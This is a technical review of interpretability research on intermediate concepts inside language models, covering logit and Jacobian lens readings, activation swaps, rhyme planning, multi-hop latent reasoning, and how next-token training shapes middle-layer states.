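Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap can fail even if the model computed the intermediate step, because the model's representation of the concept may not line up with any single token's direction. In 2024, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the unstated entity in such questions and redirected answers by patching along the directions they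 found.

### Whether "spider" already contains "eight"

The doubt about "France" and "Paris" in Qwen applies here too. If "spider" overlaps with "8" and "ant" with "6", swapping the animals also partly swaps the answers.

Nanda considers a more elaborate version of this idea for questions about capitals. "France" and "Paris" might both be built from a general "Frenchness". The model could work out in parallel that the question concerns something French and that it asks for a capital, then add the two to get "Paris" without first identifying France.

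To test the simpler version, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself, over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. At those earlier layers even a full swap of 8 for 6 does little, so a trace of 6 inside "ant" is very unlikely to be changing the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive against both versions, because if a shared "Frenchness" explained the effect, the two swaps should be about equally effective at the same depth.

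The comparison leaves out the 30% of trials in which the swap didn't work. In Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better, so the simpler explanation remains possible for that model.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested which part of the state the model relies on to answer two-step prompts. For 90 such prompts, they built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's states over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into a J-space component, made from 25 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space component held only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

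| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens's own token directions | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

So the small component has a much larger effect than the large one. Gurnee and colleagues take the fall from 28% to 6% as a sign that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. That is plausible, but holding the J-space at its original values also keeps "China" there throughout, which works against the swap. The 6% result shows that the J-space component usually decides the answer when the two parts disagree, but it is weaker evidence that the remainder cannot affect the output in any other way.

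### One concept, several uses

An intermediate result is most useful if many later computations can use it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that name a country and ask about its capital, language or continent. When they applied the same France-to-China swap in each case, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

They then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none with number words. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens's readings before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

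*JLence*, a one-person reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, got the same France-to-China result for capital, language, continent and currency. It also tested the swap on questions about Germany. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen's answer didn't change, but Gemma 2 9B gave Beijing as the capital of Germany with a probability of 72%. In Gemma, the edit seems to replace European countries more generally with China, so a successful swap doesn't guarantee that the direction represents a single concept.

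Intermediate results can also be decisions. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 received a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to choose again with a single letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one, and swapping these between the two prompts reversed the choice in both. Nanda singles out this experiment as hard to explain away because neither word is likely to follow that full stop.

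The model may need to represent a concept to avoid saying it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet sentences describing a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. They ablated the direction for "France" in the early part of the middle layers. The model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. Ablating another country's direction had a much smaller effect. In later layers, ablating "France" made the model less likely to say it under either instruction, so the same token direction apparently has different functions at different depths.

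### Arithmetic in order

Completing the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" requires two intermediate results, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. In Opus 4.5, the lens shows none of the three in the first third of the network. All three then rise in the rankings together before separating. At the last token position, 21 reaches first place about 71% of the way through the network and 42 about 79%, while 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

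This order could be a quirk of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues checked it with patching. They averaged the model's states over many prompts in which the sum in brackets equals some other number, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it equals 21. They then added the difference to the state at one layer. This changed the answer to match the new number at around 71% of the depth, but not at much earlier or later layers. The same method worked for 42 at around 79% of the depth, and for 49 in the last few layers. Because these vectors come from averages and not from the lens, the agreement is good evidence for the order. Nanda notes that the published plots show only a sample of the layers, which may make the steps look more separate than they are.

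The researchers also swapped the intermediate results in Sonnet 4.5, where the lens showed "doubled" as well as the numbers. Each of these swaps made the implied answer the model's top prediction.

| Swap | New answer | Calculation it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The first two rows are the most convincing. The same number, 63, leads to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaces, so the model is doing the rest of the calculation with the new number, and the swap isn't simply pushing some number towards the output.

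The lens shows only part of the calculation. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, and their sum, 21, was already computed when it appeared in the readings, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 had only a partial effect. When Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph from the lens's directions, most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the state that could not be named using the lens.

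Sonnet can also do arithmetic unrelated to the text it is writing. When told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting, it copied the sentence correctly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When the model also had to think silently about a topic such as citrus fruits, the answer appeared near the top of the lens readings in 72% of trials, down from 95%. The topic and the arithmetic hardly ever appeared at the same token, whereas two topics shared tokens about as often as expected by chance.

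### A rhyme chosen in advance

To write the second line of a couplet well, a model should represent a possible end word before reaching the end of the line. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active at the end of the first line, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the second line with a different rhyme.

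Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. Nanda takes this to mean that the model also works out which word would lead naturally to its planned ending. That may be right, but "the coming light" would also have been acceptable English, and one couplet can't show that the model picked "morning" because it suits "light".

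*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen3 models for this kind of backward planning and found none. Steering features for a rhyme sound changed the final word in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so these models do plan ahead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but the new words fit the new rhyme no better than the old ones did. When given the altered line without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. Claude may plan in a way that these smaller models don't, or the "morning light" example may be less typical than it looks.

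Models of similar size also differ in where they hold the planned rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, when the next rhyme is still to come, but not after the second line, when no rhyme is needed. Steering at that first line break changes the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the rhyming words, but it isn't specifically active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme.

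*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between whether a state contains information about a coming rhyme and whether the model uses it. A state is compatible with planning if a probe can recover the rhyme from it much better than from states at other positions. It counts as a site of active planning only if replacing it with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output. Swapping "fight" for "light" is a test of active planning. The poetry results didn't replicate in Qwen 3.6 27B, so the best evidence for planned rhymes in the J-space still comes from Claude.

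### English on the way to a Chinese answer

Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big") when asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find English-like intermediate readings for text in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", and the model's answer changed to 长 ("long"). The lens also showed the word "Chinese", so the model may keep the concept and the language of the reply separate.

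Nanda is more cautious about this result than about the others. Words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar directions, so swapping the English pair may also partly swap the Chinese pair. English tokens may also have somewhat larger unembedding vectors, which would place them higher in any ranked list. The readings may therefore overstate the role of English, though the model may still pass through it. Nanda suspects that models trained on more Chinese text may use a mixture.

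Models that process speech show similar intermediate results. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models that receive and produce short units of sound as well as text tokens. In one model based on Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers, the logit lens gave mostly sound tokens in the first two layers, text tokens in the middle ones and sound tokens again in the last few. For 62% of spoken words, the written form appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at some layer, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe speech. When a speaker said "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" became readable as text.

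This depended on training. Among models that Sternberg and colleagues trained themselves, the figure was 49% for one that started as a text model and then learned from sequences mixing speech and text. It was 4% without the mixed sequences and 2% without the start as a text model. A model seems to convert speech to text internally when it has learned text well and has also been trained to connect text with speech. These results come from decoding alone, so they don't yet show that the model needs the written word to continue the sentence.

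### What the swaps leave unchanged

A model can use a piece of information without using the direction that the lens finds for it. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages in Spanish and other languages, replacing the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question. Sonnet 4.5 then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted. Over eight passages, the explicit answers followed the swap almost every time, while the continuations and the detection of odd sentences hardly changed.

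"Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in all of these tasks, so we can't tell from its presence whether the model will use it. The model can presumably continue the text using the Spanish words themselves, without needing the name of the language.

In another experiment the information didn't appear in the readings at all until a question required it. The model read text broken into lines of equal width and had to do one of three things:

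- When it continued the text, it broke its own lines at about the right width, but the lens showed no numbers. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect on where the lines broke.
- When asked for the width of a line, it gave 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt. The same replacement changed the answer to 65.
- When asked for the first letter of the width, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions. The replacement changed the answer to "S".

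The results were similar over eleven passages. The question about the first letter is another two-step problem, and the model never writes down the intermediate result, which is the count. For line breaks, the model clearly has the width in some form, but it does not use that form to answer questions.

Gurnee and colleagues call computations that bypass the J-space automatic, by analogy with things people do without thinking. They say they can't predict which tasks will be automatic, and suggest that "automatic" might be defined as bypassing the J-space. Under that definition, it would be circular to say that a task bypasses the J-space because it is automatic.

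The separation may also depend on the size of the model. In all three models tested in *JLence*, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the explicit answer and also turned the continuation into fluent French. The author suggests that smaller models use these directions for everything. *JLence* also reproduced the method from a blog post's description, so variations in how the swap was done could explain some of the difference from the original results.

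### Fourteen tasks without the strongest directions

Swaps test one concept at a time. To measure the J-space's overall contribution, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest token directions in Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, over narrower or wider bands of layers. They did not ablate the direction of any token among the ten most likely outputs at each position, so that the ablation would not just delete the next word. They compared the ablated model's scores with Sonnet 4.5's normal scores and with those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

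| Result for Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Stays at or near its normal score, even with the widest band | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Falls well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |

The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems in two formats. The ablation harmed performance much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues explain that each written step stores a result in the text that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

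They describe the tasks in the first row as shallow and those in the second as needing flexible use of what the model has inferred. The trivia result fits this poorly, because recalling a single fact is one of their own examples of automatic processing. The model also mostly chooses or copies an answer in the first row, while it has to compose one in the second. The ablation spares the most likely next tokens but not words the model is preparing to write later, which the Jacobian lens is designed to find. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing planned words rather than intermediate results. The mathematics problems are a counterexample, since written reasoning involves composing a lot of text and still held up better.

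*JLence* attempted a similar ablation on Gemma 2 9B, using a fixed set of 40 directions. Removing them lowered scores on multi-step questions by 36%, but removing 40 random directions lowered scores by 32%, so the experiment gave no sign that the J-space plays a special role. As with the Spanish passages, the cause could be either the smaller model or the cruder method.

### When the second step comes too late

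Independent work on open models also finds intermediate results, and helps explain why models often get two-step questions wrong. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

A model can answer correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that the name a question starts from and the answer may have appeared together in the training text, so the model could connect them directly. It could also guess a common answer. They exclude questions where the two might have appeared together. Biran and colleagues instead remove questions that a model could answer from a shortened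 prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

Using Patchscopes to read the states, they recovered Lennon at the word "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly, and Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate name first became readable at layer 8 on average, and the answer at layer 17. Tests that included blocking attention between the two positions indicated that information about Lennon usually moves to the last position during the middle layers.

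This suggests that a model can fail even when both facts are stored in it, because each fact is available only in certain layers. If Lennon's name emerges too late, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name may already have run. In four of the six models, the intermediate name did appear in a later layer when the model answered incorrectly. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 12 for wrong answers and layer 9 for correct ones. In the other two models it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers, so lateness can't be the whole explanation.

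Biran and colleagues then took a state from a later layer and put it back at the same position in an earlier layer of a second run, so that it went through some of the layers again. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position. These figures are an upper limit on what the method can do, because they counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some correct answers could come up by luck. Still, the result suggests that the models often failed for lack of a second pass through layers they already had.

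How a model learned two facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which rules out shortcuts from earlier training. The models failed to combine two invented facts without written reasoning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Fine-tuning may store new facts in layers where the model can't use one to look up the other. This would fit the account of Biran and colleagues, but the failure alone doesn't show it.

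### How many steps fit in one pass

A chain of dependent steps in one pass can be no longer than the number of layers, because a state at one layer can use only states from the layer below, at the same or earlier positions. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses this limit to prove bounds on what a transformer can do without written reasoning, however it was trained. To run a longer chain, the model has to write a token and read it back, which sends the result through all the layers again.

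In practice, models perform far fewer reasoning steps than they have layers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, chained facts into questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required models to answer immediately. Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
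| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four steps, every model scored at or near chance. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend in the table suggests that today's best models would do better. The Gemini scores are less certain because that model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's reply and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may still have occurred.

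The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include help from filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 18% on three-step questions, about half its score with filler. Filler can't increase the maximum number of steps the model can do in sequence, because the text is fixed in advance and carries no results back to the first layer. But it gives the model more positions to work in, so the gain probably comes from doing more in parallel, perhaps by looking up the same fact several times or trying several candidates.

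Recalling facts seems to be harder for the models than chaining them. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need, so that it only had to match entries from one table to the next. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The model evidently has enough layers for four steps of this simple kind. Recalling a fact from the weights probably takes several layers, and each recall has to finish before the layers that hold the next fact.

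## What training on the final output fixes and what it leaves free

The next-token loss scores only the model's final prediction. It has no term that rewards the model for representing "spider" on the way to "8", or 21 on the way to 49. Such intermediate results can still arise in training, because backpropagation uses the final score to adjust the weights of every layer.

### How the loss reaches an intermediate state

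Let p be the vector of output probabilities, and y the vector with a 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y. If we treat the normalisation's scale ρ as a constant, as in direct logit attribution, the gradient at the final state is

g_L = W_Uᵀ (p − y) / ρ

where ᵀ stands for the transpose. For an earlier state, the chain rule adds one more factor:

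g_l = (∂h_L / ∂h_l)ᵀ g_L

*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient into the same three parts: the error p − y, the readout W_U, and the path ∂h_L / ∂h_l through the later layers. Of the three, only the path changes from layer to layer.

In the Paris and London model, suppose the next token is "Paris". The model gives it 74%, so the error is −0.26 for "Paris" and +0.26 for "London", and the gradient at the final state, g_L, is (−0.09, 0.09). A small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. That step is along (1, −1), the direction for "Paris" minus the direction for "London". If the MLP adds the same vector whatever it receives, any change to the state after attention reaches the final state unchanged, so both states get the same gradient.

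Each layer's weights then change to move its update slightly against the gradient. The loss shapes every layer in this way, but it doesn't give any layer a target vector that its state should equal. The gradient gives only the small change that would reduce the loss with the later layers as they are, so it changes when they do. When the model already gives the correct next token a probability near 1, p − y is close to zero, and the gradient almost vanishes at every layer, whatever the intermediate states contain.

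### Two models with the same output

We can change the toy model's intermediate state without changing its output. To do this, we have attention write an extra (5, 0). The MLP then subtracts (5, 0) from its input before it computes anything, and again from what it writes.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Attention update | (0, 2) | (5, 2) |
| State after attention | (1, 2) | (6, 2) |
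| Logit lens on that state | 35% "Paris" | 71% "Paris" |
| MLP update | (3, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Final state | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Model's output | 74% "Paris" | 74% "Paris" |

The logit lens now gives "Paris" where it used to give "London". Direct logit attribution now attributes "Paris" to attention instead of the MLP, because attention's term in the difference between the two logits goes from −0.69 to 1.03 and the MLP's goes from 1.37 to −0.34. Both methods still measure what they are defined to measure. A tuned lens would give 74% in both versions, because in the new version it would learn the constant (−2, −1) instead of (3, −1).

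The two versions have the same loss. The gradient at the state after attention is also the same, because shifting the MLP's input and output by a constant leaves its derivative unchanged. If an earlier layer writes an extra vector c, replacing a later layer's F(h) with F(h − c) − c compensates exactly, for any c.

Real layers have somewhat less freedom. To cancel what an earlier layer wrote, an MLP would also have to correct for the change of scale, because it reads a normalised copy of the state. A layer can also cancel only what its weights allow it to compute. But layers do sometimes remove what earlier layers wrote, as Janiak and colleagues measured in a small model. A commenter on *interpreting GPT* speculates that a model might use the directions of very unlikely tokens as working space in the middle layers and clear them before the end. If so, some nonsense readings would come from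 real computation.

The loss constrains what information the states contain. After layer 20, the states at all positions must together hold whatever the later layers need, in a form those layers can use. If none of these states held information about the Colosseum, the model could predict "Rome" only by guessing.

### Why trained models are partly readable anyway

Because training leaves the middle states so free, it is surprising that unembedding one ever gives sensible words. nostalgebraist's two explanations were that layers add to the state instead of replacing it, and that training penalises large weights.

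Each layer adds to the state by design, and an experiment by Yin and colleagues gives some evidence that this keeps trained models in one coordinate system. They split a network into modules, block the gradient between modules, and train each module to predict the next token through its own small extra network, or head. All heads normally use a copy of the final unembedding matrix. When the researchers gave each module of a 40-million-parameter model a differently rotated copy, perplexity rose by up to 13.3, even though rotation loses no information. Even a random matrix worked better when all heads shared it than when each had its own. A residual network evidently predicts less well when it has to change coordinates between modules. However, this training was unusual in requiring every module to support a prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary training keeps the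 coordinates fixed.

The argument from weight decay, the penalty on large weights, is more speculative. The penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights. If an update's size is proportional to the weights that produce it, a change of 4 in a single layer adds a penalty of 16, while four changes of 1 add 4 in total. Calculated the same way, the penalty is 14 for the updates in the original toy model and 34 for those in the altered version, so weight decay would push training toward the original, although the loss does not.

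nostalgebraist noticed a problem with this account. If the state changes gradually from input to output, the early states should resemble the input, but in GPT-2 the lens showed something else after the very first layer. Training otherwise identical models with and without weight decay would be a direct test of the argument.

Nanda gives a different argument in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. Many parts of a model can produce the concept "basketball", and many others can use it. If each pair had its own direction for the concept, the model would have to learn the same connections many times. One shared direction per layer is more efficient, much as programmers give a piece of code one interface for the rest of the program to call. Nanda expects exceptions where only one circuit reads what another writes.

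This explains why there might be one direction, but not why that direction would be related to the output token "basketball". Nanda guesses that this is a coordination problem, in which any direction would work as long as all the parts of the model use the same one. Each training example may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction, and over many examples these mostly cancel. The output direction for "basketball" is the exception, because the model has to output that word in some contexts, so the gradient repeatedly reinforces that direction.

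Both steps are conjectures, and Nanda presents them that way. They fit the finding that one France-to-China swap changes the capital, the language and the continent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that the Jacobian lens's token directions connect to the model's weights more broadly than other vectors do, both in the parts that write to the stream and in those that read from it. We would expect this of a shared format, but it doesn't show how training produced one.

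### States also serve later tokens

The gradient above includes only the loss at the state's own position. Attention lets later positions read the state, so their losses reach it too. The full gradient for a state at position t is

g_(l,t) = Σ_(t'≥t) (∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t))ᵀ g_(L,t')

The Jacobian lens averages these same derivatives, without the transpose. It therefore decodes a state through the same kind of connection that training used to shape that state, which may be one reason it reveals concepts the model isn't about to output.

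The final state is an exception because no attention layer comes after it, so it affects only its own next-token prediction. Information that matters only for later tokens has to be available before the last layer's attention, and the model can discard it afterwards.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, measured how well later tokens can be predicted from a single state in GPT-J-6B. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", so the state at "in" might already contain information about "York". They put such states into a different prompt, made of ten trained vectors, then supplied the token the model had originally produced next and checked whether the model predicted the one after that. With states from the middle of the model's 28 layers, it did so more than 48% of the time. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before,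 was right 20.1% of the time, so the states contributed a lot of information beyond the supplied token.

Accuracy peaked around layer 14, which fits the idea that information for later tokens can fade before the last layer. It rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so average accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary text. The trained prompt may also have helped compute the answer, as a tuned lens can.

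### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons a state could contain information about later tokens, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. With pre-caching, training to reduce the loss at later positions has led the model to compute something that doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

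To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position sends no gradient to the states at earlier positions. Later positions can still read those earlier states, but training never adjusts the states to improve later predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first experiment used an artificial task whose input is a series of random numbers. The target at each position is usually the current number x, but with probability q it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer model does much better if each position computes its own sine in advance than if the position that needs the sum has to compute all ten at once. At q = 0.01, about 90% of these sines are never needed, but probes showed that the ordinary model computed them anyway. Its loss, divided by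 q, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

Preparation mattered much less for real text. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on passages of 64 tokens, the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the reduction in loss from context without preparing anything for later positions. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to draw on.

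The gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with scale in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started with ordinary pretrained models and trained them further, either myopically or in the ordinary way. The myopic models could therefore have kept some features that prepare for later tokens, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which left little later text to prepare for.

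Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap. They trained small models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Their text and models differ from those in the earlier study, and so does the point where they block the gradient. Wu and colleagues block it at the earlier state, so later losses still train the matrices that turn that state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after those matrices, which then learn only from positions attending to themselves. Part of the gap may therefore come from poorly trained attention, rather than from the myopic models' inability to compute information for later positions in advance.

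Rofin and colleagues also identify another source, besides pre-caching, of features that don't help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops because it helps at one position will also appear at others. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, they looked at squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes recovered the state of these squares less well than that of the relevant ones, but better than chance. The next-token loss at the same position did not measurably contribute to the model's representation of these squares. Losses at later positions contributed a little, and the shared weights apparently contributed more.

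Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next token. Features that affected one far more than the other were often related to code or other formal text. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single state. These maps made less use of the features that mostly affect later positions, which Rofin and colleagues call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is good evidence that ordinary next-token features explain why such maps work, but it doesn't show that models rarely prepare for later tokens. A feature that tracks an open bracket, for example, can be essential later without indicating any of the next five tokens.

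Training can also directly require information about later tokens. In multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model predicts several upcoming tokens from one position. The later tokens' losses then reach that position without going through attention, and the model can no longer discard all information about those tokens before the final state. DeepSeek-V4 has an additional objective of this kind.

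This doesn't necessarily make a large difference to how far ahead the states encode information about upcoming tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared the two objectives on finding a path through a graph. Under both, the model's computation before it answered carried a lot of information about tokens well beyond the next one. On sequences from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. The task's requirements may therefore matter as much as the objective.

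### Training the middle layers to predict

Another change to training does give intermediate states something like a target. Early-exit models stop at a middle layer when the prediction there is good enough, which saves computation. One way to make those predictions better is to add a loss for each exit:

total loss = Σ_l c_l · loss(h_l)

where loss(h_l) is the next-token loss from unembedding h_l, and c_l sets how much that layer counts. The gradient at h_l now has a term of its own that doesn't depend on the later layers. This would break the tie between the two toy models. If "Paris" comes next, the loss from unembedding the state after attention is 1.06 in the original and 0.34 in the altered version.

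*LayerSkip* (2024) combines exit losses with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. During generation, the early layers draft tokens and the remaining layers check them.

Yin and colleagues' method goes further, because a module gets no gradient from the modules after it. On Wikipedia text, a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 21.61 with ordinary training, 22.29 with two 12-layer modules, and 23.59 with four six-layer modules. A reader of *interpreting GPT* had expected a model to perform very poorly if every layer had to give its best guess at the next token. Yin and colleagues' models did far better than that, but training modules of six or twelve layers is a much looser requirement than asking for a prediction from every layer.

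The exits of these models behave like successive drafts of one prediction, agreeing with the final top token 71% to 75% of the time. In an ordinarily trained model, the intermediate layers agreed with the model's final top token only 16% to 51% of the time when read through its own unembedding. The comparison favors the exits, because each has a head with two extra transformer blocks. Still, ordinary training clearly doesn't produce the readable intermediate predictions that a model can learn to make.

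Early exits in ordinary models may be getting less useful. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, applied the unembedding directly to each layer's output and compared the resulting logits with the final ones. They estimated what share of the layers a model could skip without losing more than about five percentage points of accuracy. They assumed that the similarity between each layer's logits and the final ones was known in advance, so the estimate is optimistic for exits chosen by that similarity. Their general score doesn't depend on accuracy and is higher when states resemble the final one at earlier layers.

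| Model | General score | Layers skipped, knowledge questions | Layers skipped, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit, and that continued pretraining and post-training make models even less suited to it. They suggest that newer models have fewer redundant layers. That may be true, but the table doesn't show a steady decline, and GPT-OSS does better than Llama 2. The method also can't distinguish a layer that hasn't computed the answer from one that holds it in a form the unembedding can't decode. Ordinary training doesn't keep the middle layers decodable, so new training recipes could make them less so without changing how early the model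 computes its answer.

### Leaving extra computation unscored

Latent-reasoning models, by contrast, add steps of internal computation between the input and the answer, and most of those steps have no loss of their own.

In *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026), the WeChat AI Team turns each token into several copies with separate embeddings. The model processes the copies as one longer text, and only the last copy of each token has to predict the next token. The largest model has 617 billion parameters and improved on all nine benchmarks in the main comparison. To test whether the other copies should also predict the next token, the team trained several versions of a 6-billion-parameter model.

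| Version | Loss | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra copies | 1.908 | 68.7% |
| Two copies, loss on both | 1.880 | 65.8% |
| Two copies, outputs added together | 1.877 | 71.9% |
| Two copies, loss on the last only | 1.874 | 74.3% |

Scoring both copies gave slightly higher loss than scoring only one, perhaps because a state that doesn't have to encode a prediction has more capacity for other computation. The copies add positions rather than layers, so the result applies to early exits only by analogy.

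The unscored copies are still partly readable. In an 8-billion-parameter model with eight copies per token, the team unembedded the final state of each copy. An intermediate copy's top token differed from the last copy's at most about 63% of the time, and its distribution was usually more spread out. The team suggests that the earlier copies keep more candidates open and the last one narrows them down. But the copies may have inherited much of their readability, because the model started as an ordinary one, trained to predict the next token at every position, and the new copies began as duplicates of existing ones.

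*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) looks for individual reasoning steps in CODI, a method that trains a model to replace written reasoning with a few internal vectors. A teacher version of the model writes out its steps, while a student version uses six vectors instead. Training scores the student's answer and pulls the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's, but it sets no target for the six vectors themselves.

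The task was to start from a number and repeatedly multiply by the next input and add 1, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With two steps, the intermediate number was readable with the logit lens at all six vectors, but patching restored the right answer only at the early ones. With three steps, both intermediate numbers were readable, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were.

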